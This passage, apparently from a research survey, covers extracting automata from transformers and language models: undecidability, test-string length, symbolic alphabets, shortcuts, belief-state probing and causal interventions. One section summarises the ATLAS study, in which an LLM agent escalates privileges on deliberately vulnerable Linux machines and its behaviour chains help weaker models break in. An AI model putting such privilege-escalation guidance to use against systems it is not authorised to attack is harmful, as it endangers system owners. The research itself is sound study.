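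For strings of bounded length, this approximate problem is NP-hard, even for networks with finite precision. This result has limited relevance to extraction, because the network in the proof has no memory and the difficulty comes from the automaton, which can follow several paths for the same string. The proof does not cover PDFAs, which follow only one path.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one string, even if the program corresponds to a transformer with only two layers. A program accepts no strings exactly when it is equivalent to the one-state DFA that rejects everything, so checking even this simplest hypothesis is undecidable.

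The proof turns equations into languages. To express multiplication, Yang and colleagues use strings of the form

$$x^n\,(z^n\,y\,Z^n\,Y)^m .$$

With $n=2$ and $m=3$, the string is `xx` followed by three copies of `zzyZZY`. It contains two `x`s, three `y`s and six `z`s, and in every string of this form, the number of `z`s is the number of `x`s times the number of `y`s. C-RASP can enforce the pattern by comparing counts. For example, at each `y`, the number of `z`s so far must exceed the number of `Z`s by the number of `x`s. One can encode any polynomial equation in whole numbers by joining such strings, and the program accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution.

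The result applies to softmax transformers that do not round numbers inside attention and can therefore weigh any number of positions equally. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that softmax transformers can simulate any Turing machine if they write out intermediate steps. No general procedure can therefore decide whether these transformers are equivalent to an automaton, either.

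A real model has finite precision and a limited context, so one could in principle check an automaton against it by trying every string. GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens, which allows about $10^{4814}$ strings of that length. The practical obstacle is therefore the number of strings rather than undecidability, but the undecidability proofs are still a reason not to expect a shortcut that works for every network.

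### Errors beyond the tested length

Since exact checks are out of reach, extraction algorithms test a sample of strings, and their results depend heavily on how long those strings are. For transformers that do not round inside attention, the undecidability result implies that there is no computable limit on the length needed. For transformers that do round there, Yang and colleagues show that a length exponential in the size of the network is enough and sometimes necessary. With $p$ bits of precision, a one-layer transformer can accept exactly the strings that contain at least $2^p$ `a`s. If $p$ is 16, it rejects every string of up to 65,535 symbols. L* would therefore return a one-state DFA that rejects everything, instead of the correct DFA with 65,537 states, unless it tested a longer string.

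*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives explicit formulas for a sufficient length. The paper covers transformers with fixed precision and no positional information. Each corresponds to a DFA that can stay in a state but can never return to one it has left. Roughly, once a symbol is available to attention, later symbols cannot remove it. A DFA that compares two such transformers, and moves to a special state when their outputs differ, also never returns to a state it has left. If any string leads to the special state, so does a string no longer than the longest chain of states.

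One of the two limits on the length of this chain grows as $|\mathbb{F}|^{D+1}$, where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is how many values a number can take and $D$ is the width of an attention head. With 256 values and a width of four, this is more than a trillion. The other limit does not depend on the width and, for two symbols, grows only as the square of the number of layers, but it rises steeply with the size of the alphabet. The true length may be far below both limits. The theorem also has a narrow scope. It excludes even the DFA for $(01)^*$, which keeps returning to its start state, and it excludes GPT-2, which has position vectors.

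A second result from Henry and colleagues is more useful for choosing test strings. In a random string over $s$ symbols, each new symbol has at least a $1/s$ chance of moving the comparison DFA to its next state. If there are two symbols and the longest chain has 20 steps, a random string of 20 symbols is guaranteed only a $2^{-20}$ chance, or about one in a million, of reaching the end of the chain. A string of 40 symbols is guaranteed a 56% chance, so doubling the length reduces the number of strings the theorem requires by a factor of about 590,000. Once the strings are clearly longer than the chain, extra length helps little, and it is better to use more strings.

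Henry and colleagues derived this result for training data, and their experiments agree with the prediction that a few long strings can be more useful than many short ones. The argument should also hold for testing an extracted automaton, because it concerns how often strings of a given length reveal a difference between two machines. But it assumes uniformly random strings, and most random sequences of tokens are nothing like the text a language model normally processes.

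String length also explains why the automata for prompted language models predicted errors least reliably on Dyck-(1,4). Bhattamishra and colleagues extracted these automata mostly from strings of fewer than 20 symbols. More than 90 of the first 100 errors they predicted were real, and the share fell only among the longer strings later in the list of predictions.

### Restricting the alphabet

The polynomial-time learner for models of low logit rank avoids the limit on states by giving up discrete states, but a person cannot read the result. The other remedies reduce the number of symbols.

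The simplest way to handle a large vocabulary is to forbid most of its tokens. In their work with GPT-2, Carrasco and colleagues used a guiding automaton that permitted only the ten digits. For 1,000 states and 100 test words, this would reduce the table from five billion entries to one million. When they permitted 994 numeric tokens, extraction was much less successful.

A guide excludes the continuations it doesn't allow and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 100%. The extracted PDFA therefore doesn't show how likely the allowed continuations were in the original model. For example, if the guide allows only digits where GPT-2 would normally continue with a word, GPT-2 might give the ten digits a total probability of 1%, but their total in the PDFA would be 100%. The DFAs for prompted models have the same limitation, because those models could also output only a few symbols.

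A guide also does not solve the problem of checking equivalence. Carrasco and colleagues could use an exact check in their speed tests, where the targets were PDFAs. For GPT-2, they had to rely on random walks, which may miss differences in rarely visited branches.

### Symbolic alphabets

A symbolic automaton keeps all the symbols but groups them. Its transitions have conditions such as "any digit" or "any letter except `q`", so a state with 50,257 possible next tokens may need only a few transitions. If one token could represent each of 20 groups, 1,000 states and 100 test words would require two million entries.

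Grouping tokens to reduce queries works only if the tokens in a group have the same effect. Either someone chooses the groups in advance or the learner infers them from the tokens it has tried, and in both cases the learner leaves most tokens untested in most states. If a model treats one number differently from the others, perhaps because it occurs in a well-known phrase, the automaton will be wrong about that number. Finding such exceptions would require testing the tokens in a group individually, which grouping was meant to avoid.

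In Carrasco and colleagues' guides, phrases serve as single symbols, which makes the strings shorter. But each phrase stands for one particular sequence of tokens, so these symbols do not group alternatives as a symbolic automaton does.

Grouping letters also does not help with copying. After the `#`, each letter is correct in some states and wrong in others, so treating several letters as one group would lose information that the task requires.

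### Abstract actions in the traces of agents

A much coarser grouping makes it possible to build automata for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, studied an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. They ran it 20 times on each of 12 machines, with at most 20 turns per run, and then built a model of its behaviour as follows:

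1. A language model reads the commands and outputs from all runs and proposes categories for them. One category of output, for example, is the discovery of administrator permissions that the agent can exploit.
2. The language model merges categories that mean the same thing.
3. It goes through each run again and replaces every command and its output with a pair of categories.
4. Alergia, an algorithm from 1994, arranges the resulting sequences in a tree and merges nodes with similar futures. The result is a Markov chain, in which each state has a pair of categories as its label and each transition has a probability.

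Two states can have the same label if what follows them differs, so the chain can capture some of the history that the labels leave out. The chains for two of the machines had 57 and 41 states. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced each to seven states by removing detours and merging loops. In one of them, the agent always began by exploring, and the decisive step was reading the history of earlier commands.

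This approach avoids the two main scaling problems of L* because its alphabet is a limited set of categories and it sends no queries. But without queries, there are no counterexamples. The chain describes what happened in 20 runs, and the procedure doesn't test what the agent would do in situations that did not come up. In the chain for one machine, the agent succeeded immediately in 30% of the cases where it discovered exploitable permissions. If all 20 runs reached that point, 30% is six runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%.

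Adding queries would also be difficult, because L* needs a definite answer for each string of symbols, but a sequence of categories corresponds to many different sequences of commands and outputs, and the agent may react differently to each. The same language model that powered the agent also assigned the categories, and a miscategorized command distorts the chain in a way that can't be detected from the chain alone.

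Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested whether the chains could help weaker language models with the same machines, but did not measure how well the chains predict new runs. In the most successful version, a program followed the chain during each attempt and suggested one command at a time. Each model made 60 attempts per method.

| Help from the chain | Successes, 8-billion-parameter model | Successes, 14-billion-parameter model |
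|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Most common path to success | 1 | 7 |
| Short written strategy | 5 | 7 |
| Detailed written strategy | 5 | 13 |
| One suggestion at a time | 17 | 23 |

The chains clearly contain useful information about how to break into these machines, but this does not show that they describe the agent faithfully. A list of commands that had worked before might have helped too, and the comparison did not include one. The program that made the suggestions also had access to such commands, because Lopez-Miguel and colleagues store the frequent ones for each category.

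Simplifying the chain deliberately removes detail, but it can also hide important steps. On one machine, reading a particular file was important to success, but the simplified chain partly hid this step in a merged group of 11 states that mainly represented exploration. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues expect that longer runs and more varied tasks may make good categories harder to find. They leave open whether a useful model should cover all of an agent's behaviour coarsely or part of it in detail.

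## What an extracted automaton or program shows about mechanism

L* learns only from a network's outputs, so even a perfectly faithful automaton doesn't show how the network computes them. If two networks give the same output on every string, L* returns the same minimal automaton for both, however differently they work inside. For Parity, one network might flip a single hidden value at every `1`, while another counts all the ones at once and checks whether the total is odd. L* extracts the same two-state automaton from both.

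### Shortcuts that skip the states

A transformer that simulated an automaton one transition per layer would need 100 layers for a string of 100 symbols. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how shallow a transformer can be and still compute the same result. It defines a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length $T$ of the string. The paper looks for shortcuts of moderate width, because a wide enough network could memorize the answer for every string.

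Every finite automaton has such a shortcut. The trick is to store functions instead of states. Each symbol defines a function that gives the next state for every possible current state, and the network can combine the functions of neighbouring symbols before it knows which state the automaton is in. For $(01)^*$, with start state A, state B after a `0` and dead state C, the functions are:

| Piece of the string | From A | From B | From C |
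|---|---|---|---|
| `0` | B | C | C |
| `1` | C | A | C |
| `01` | A | C | C |
| `0101` | A | C | C |

One layer combines `0` and `1` into `01`, and the next combines two copies of `01` into `0101`. Applying the function for `0101` to the start state gives A, so the string is valid. Each layer doubles the length of the pieces, so about seven layers are enough for 100 symbols and ten for 1,024. The layers compute the state after the fourth symbol without using the state after the third.

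Many automata have even shallower shortcuts:

| Automaton | Depth that suffices | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with states $Q$ | proportional to $\log T$ | combine functions in pairs |
| Any "solvable" one | at most proportional to $\lvert Q\rvert^2 \log \lvert Q\rvert$, for any $T$ | split it into counters and resettable memories |
| Walk on a line of squares | 2 | find the last contact with either end |
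| Parity | 1 | count the ones, then take the remainder |

An automaton is non-solvable if its transitions contain certain complicated groups, such as the group of all rearrangements of five objects. Liu and colleagues prove that no constant depth is enough for non-solvable automata unless two classes of circuits are equal, which most theorists believe is false.

In the Parity construction, attention spreads evenly over the string and returns the fraction of ones, which is 3/5 for `10110`. The feed-forward part multiplies this by the length to get 3, then looks up whether 3 is odd. This lookup needs an entry for every possible count, so testing a network on rare counts could reveal the mechanism from its outputs alone. Random 100-bit training strings almost never contain 80 ones, so a network that counts may have no correct entry for 80. There is no similar reason to expect errors from a network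 that flips a bit at each `1`.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs at some depth exceeded 99% accuracy, so these networks cannot have used one layer per transition. On Parity, accuracy fell as the share of ones moved away from the 50% used in training, and the errors depended on the number of ones, while an LSTM remained perfectly accurate. In a network trained on a walk along a line with two ends, some attention heads located the last contact with an end, as in the researchers' two-layer construction. The researchers do not claim that the trained networks fully match their constructions, and they could interpret only a few simple networks.

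### Whether the state must appear somewhere

Adriaensen and Maene, who extract states from a transformer's last activations, argue that any transformer recognizing a regular language must simulate a state. Their claim is compatible with shortcuts, since a shortcut can produce the current state without passing through the earlier ones.

However, the last layer's activations need not separate every state if several states have the same training label. In $D_4$, the language of brackets nested up to four deep, either bracket may follow when one, two or three brackets are open. A network trained to predict the permitted next symbols can therefore merge these three levels in its last layer. An extracted DFA still needs three states for them, since the levels differ in what may follow later. The network's behaviour distinguishes these states, but they need not correspond to three regions of any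 one layer.

### The bracket test

The minimal DFA for $D_4$ has six states, one for each nesting level from 0 to 4 plus a dead state. The four-line program that Huang and colleagues recovered compares the shares of `a` (the opening bracket), `b` (the closing bracket) and the start marker, and has no levels. The two always give the same result on valid prefixes, because the nesting level is the number of `a`s minus the number of `b`s.

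The invalid string `ba` separates them. The DFA enters its dead state at the `b` and permits nothing afterwards. The program finds equal shares of one third each, exactly as it does after the valid string `ab`, so it must give the same answer: an `a` may follow, or the string may end. This holds however the small neural network inside the program treats unfamiliar inputs, since `ab` supplies it with the same numbers. (After `b` alone the shares match no valid prefix, so the program's answer there is an extrapolation.)

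Another possible computation is the walk on five squares, which lacks a dead state and ignores a closing bracket at level 0. It also agrees with the DFA on every valid prefix. The string `aaaaab`, which nests one bracket too deep, separates all three as well:

| Computation | Permitted after `ba` | Permitted after `aaaaab` |
|---|---|---|
| Six-state DFA | nothing | nothing |
| Walk on five squares | `a` or `b` | `a` or `b` |
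| Counting program | `a` or end | `b` |

Running the network on these two strings would rule out at least two of the candidates, but it would not prove that the third is correct. A network could count brackets and use a separate head to detect violations, and its outputs would then look like the DFA's. If a network moved from level to level but allowed negative levels and levels above four, its outputs would look like the counting program's.

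The published experiments do not settle the matter, because Huang and colleagues trained these networks only on valid strings. Training therefore did not determine what the $D_4$ network should do after `ba`. They had considered including invalid strings, but random ones are usually too easy to recognize, and in preliminary experiments with harder ones, made by altering valid strings, the networks still learned shortcuts on the bracket languages. Pruning also kept only the parts of the network that mattered on the strings used for pruning, so it may have removed a part that responds to order and would matter here. The program's definite prediction about `ba` could therefore be wrong.

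### Telling algorithms apart inside a language model

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for the algorithm itself. They trained language models to follow a sequence of rearrangements of three or five objects and report the order after each one. With three objects there are six possible orders, so an extracted Moore machine would have six states whatever algorithm the model used. The researchers compared four candidates:

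| Algorithm | What the vectors contain | Layers for 100 rearrangements | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | the current order, one more step per layer | about 100 | no |
| Parallel | the final order after a fixed number of layers | constant | no |
| Associative | the combined effect of ever longer pieces | about 7 | yes |
| Parity first | the parity early on, the rest as in the associative algorithm | about 7 | yes |

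The associative algorithm resembles the general shortcut of Liu and colleagues. The other algorithm the models learned uses parity, which is whether a rearrangement consists of an even or an odd number of swaps. Parity is easier to compute than the full order, and with three objects it rules out three of the six possible orders.

To distinguish the candidates, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, ran the model on the altered input, and at one layer overwrote the vectors for the first few positions with those from the original run. If the original answer returned, the information about the first rearrangement was still in those positions at that layer. A step-by-step algorithm would move this information forward one position per layer, but in the models the number of positions that had to be restored grew exponentially with depth, as expected from the associative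 algorithm. In models of the parity-first type, restoring part of the sequence at the middle layers produced answers with the wrong parity, as expected from that algorithm. Linear classifiers trained on the vectors gave results consistent with these in every model.

The main model, Pythia-160M, has only 12 layers, which makes ruling out the step-by-step algorithm less surprising. The evidence for the other two algorithms is stronger, since it combines interventions, classifiers and patterns of error. But Li and colleagues stress that although a model using one of these algorithms would have to show the matching patterns, a model doing something more complicated might show them too.

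The order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-first algorithms. Pretrained Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm, while those that started untrained usually learned the parity-first one. When the pretrained models were first trained to predict parity, they usually learned the parity-first algorithm instead. The two types of model made different errors on long sequences. Parity-first models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the order right, while associative models began to fail at both at the same length. An automaton extracted from short strings would miss this difference, but one extracted from strings that included the longer lengths could capture it.

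### Belief states

When a source produces text at random, its hidden state is usually uncertain, so the best predictor keeps a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, called a belief state. Suppose a source endlessly repeats a `0`, a `1` and a random bit, and the reader does not know where in the cycle the text begins. After `01`, the next bit must be the random one. After `10`, the next bit is either the fixed `0` or the fixed `1`, with equal probability. In both cases the next bit is equally likely to be `0` or `1`, but only after `01` is the bit following it certain to be `0`.

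Each new symbol turns one belief state into exactly one other, so belief states can serve as the states of a PDFA. If $\eta$ is the belief as a row vector, and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of producing $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This is the update of a weighted automaton, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

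In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on such sources and used linear regression to look for the beliefs in the transformers' vectors. For a source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the regression recovered this pattern from the last layer. The pattern emerged gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

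A second source produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues could recover these states from all layers combined, but not from the last layer alone. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched the true distances closely ($R^2 = 0.95$), and matched differences in next-bit predictions much less well (0.31). This supports Adriaensen and Maene's view that the network represents a state, but not their choice of where to look for it. An extractor that divides up only the last layer could miss distinctions that the network makes in earlier layers.

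In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) connect these patterns to the computation. Attention processes positions in parallel, so it cannot apply the update above one symbol at a time. They modified the equations to fit this limit and could then predict attention patterns, the vectors that heads write, and the geometry of the beliefs. These predictions test much more than whether one can read a belief from the activations.

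### When a readable state is not a used one

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether changing the belief recovered from Shai and colleagues' three-state network changes the network's prediction. They compared ordinary regression with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and with a method that searches directly for directions that have the right effect when changed. The errors in the table are mean squared errors, and the last column gives the largest angle between each method's plane and the plane found by the direct search.

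| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error after changing it | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Ridge regression | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 28.9° |
| Direct search | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 0° |

Ordinary regression decoded the belief about 40 times more accurately than ridge regression, but changing the activations along the directions it found had almost no effect on the network's predictions. This is because ordinary regression sets the weight along each principal direction of the activations to the covariance with the target divided by the variance, so a direction that hardly varies can get a very large weight from a tiny covariance. For example, a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.00001 give a weight of 100, while a covariance of 1 and a variance of 5 give only 0.2. Ridge regression adds a constant to the variance, which limits the first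 weight.

The original finding holds with a correction, because the network does contain directions that carry the belief and affect its predictions, but the first regression found the wrong ones. Emneby and colleagues chose the strength of the ridge penalty by its effect in interventions, so another penalty would not necessarily improve on ordinary regression. They found the same pattern for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, a general language model, where intervening along the ordinary regression's direction did no better than not intervening.

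*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested discrete states in a similar way. Its method resembles the older extractors for recurrent networks. It groups a transformer's activations into four clusters, treats each cluster as a state, and counts the transitions between them. The training data came from sources with four hidden states, so the true transition probabilities were known. The sources differed in how clearly each symbol indicated the hidden state. The first three columns of figures give the distance from the true transitions, where lower is better. The last column gives how much more the output changed after swapping in an activation from a different cluster than after swapping in one from the same cluster.

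| Hidden state | Trained network | Untrained network | Random states | Effect of swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to infer | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 | 0.227 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.072 |
| Hard to infer | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 | 0.002 |

In the easy case, an untrained network gave almost the same automaton as a trained one. The clusters probably reflected the latest symbols, which are present in any transformer's activations and reveal much about the hidden state. A plausible transition diagram is therefore poor evidence that training created its states. The swaps are better evidence because they show that the trained network's output depended on an activation's cluster. Training clearly improved the diagram only in the medium case.

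The same caution applies to more natural text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) steered a language model among eight hidden states while it wrote, then trained a second model on the resulting text. Ridge regression recovered beliefs about the hidden state from the second model's activations. But the $R^2$ for a control model, trained on text where the eight states appeared equally often but did not follow the transition rule, came within about 0.08. Most of what the regression recovered therefore did not require knowledge of the transitions.

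### Why one component is not enough

To generate brackets of several types, a model must track the type of the last unclosed bracket. The obvious solution is an attention head that attends to that bracket, as a parser would read the top of a stack. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a two-layer transformer can also do this with attention spread evenly over the whole string, so its attention pattern contains no information about the task. The first layer gives each bracket a vector for its type and depth. In the second, the contributions of matched brackets cancel, so only the unclosed brackets affect the result.

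Ordinary training also produced such variety. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks on two types of bracket nested up to four deep. All the networks predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two networks' patterns on a test string was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer to supply only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, so the variation depends strongly on how much the architecture constrains the network.

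They also proved that inspecting a single weight matrix can be uninformative, because two transformers that compute different functions can share that matrix. The proof constructs both transformers by pruning a much larger random network, so it shows that such pairs exist but gives little indication of how often training produces them.

A D-RASP program follows signals through the whole network, so it avoids the main error that Wen and colleagues describe. Readers can still misread its individual lines. For example, someone who saw only the first lines of the $D_2$ program might not realize that later lines compensate for the program's unequal attention to the two brackets.

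### Whether two networks share a mechanism

Sun and Toneva propose a test that does not require anyone to describe the mechanism first. They regard two mechanisms as the same if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, the test compares the networks' internal vectors:

1. For each network, find the components that matter for the task. Alter some of the others to get a variant that should still use the same mechanism.
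2. Measure how well a linear map can convert one network's vectors into another's.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network, and repeat with many variants.

The score is 1 if a network's own variant is closer only half the time, meaning the two networks are indistinguishable, and 0 if it is always closer. On networks built from the six hand-written programs for recognizing permutations, the score averaged 0.43 among the four programs that sort and 0.01 between those that sort and those that count. The score therefore reflects broad similarity as well as exact identity.

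The researchers then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This is encouraging, but models in one family also share an architecture and much of their training, which could make their vectors similar even if their circuits differed. The test also requires a known circuit for each model, and it would classify two networks as different if they follow the same algorithm but encode its variables in ways that no linear map connects.

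The answer also depends on how finely one describes a mechanism. Huang and colleagues' networks for finding the most frequent character had different connections but all yielded the same program. They therefore share a mechanism when described as programs, but not when described as circuits.

### Outputs, activations and causal effects

For questions about mechanism, the methods rank according to what they test, from weakest to strongest:

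| What the method tests | Examples | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | L* and its extensions, PDFA and spectral extraction | the network behaves like this automaton on the strings tested |
| Activations | clustering, linear regression on beliefs | one can read the state from the network's vectors |
| Causal effect | swapping activations, restoring part of a run, pruning | the output depends on these vectors or connections |

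Partition refinement belongs between the first two rows because it uses activations only to guide its search for counterexamples. The ranking does not apply to Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer because their designers fixed the form of the mechanism before training.

An automaton tested on thousands of strings may be a better guide to which strings a model will accept than a careful intervention on a few dozen.

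Translation into D-RASP ranks highest among the extraction methods because pruning intervenes on the network itself. But it mainly tests whether removing something leaves the output unchanged. A harder test is to change a variable and see whether the output changes as the program predicts, which is how Emneby and colleagues exposed the misleading regression. In the $D_4$ network, one could take the average that attention computes after `aaaa` and insert it while the network processes `ab`. According to the program, the network should then permit only a closing bracket. Match accuracy, which Huang and colleagues use to judge their programs, does not include such tests.
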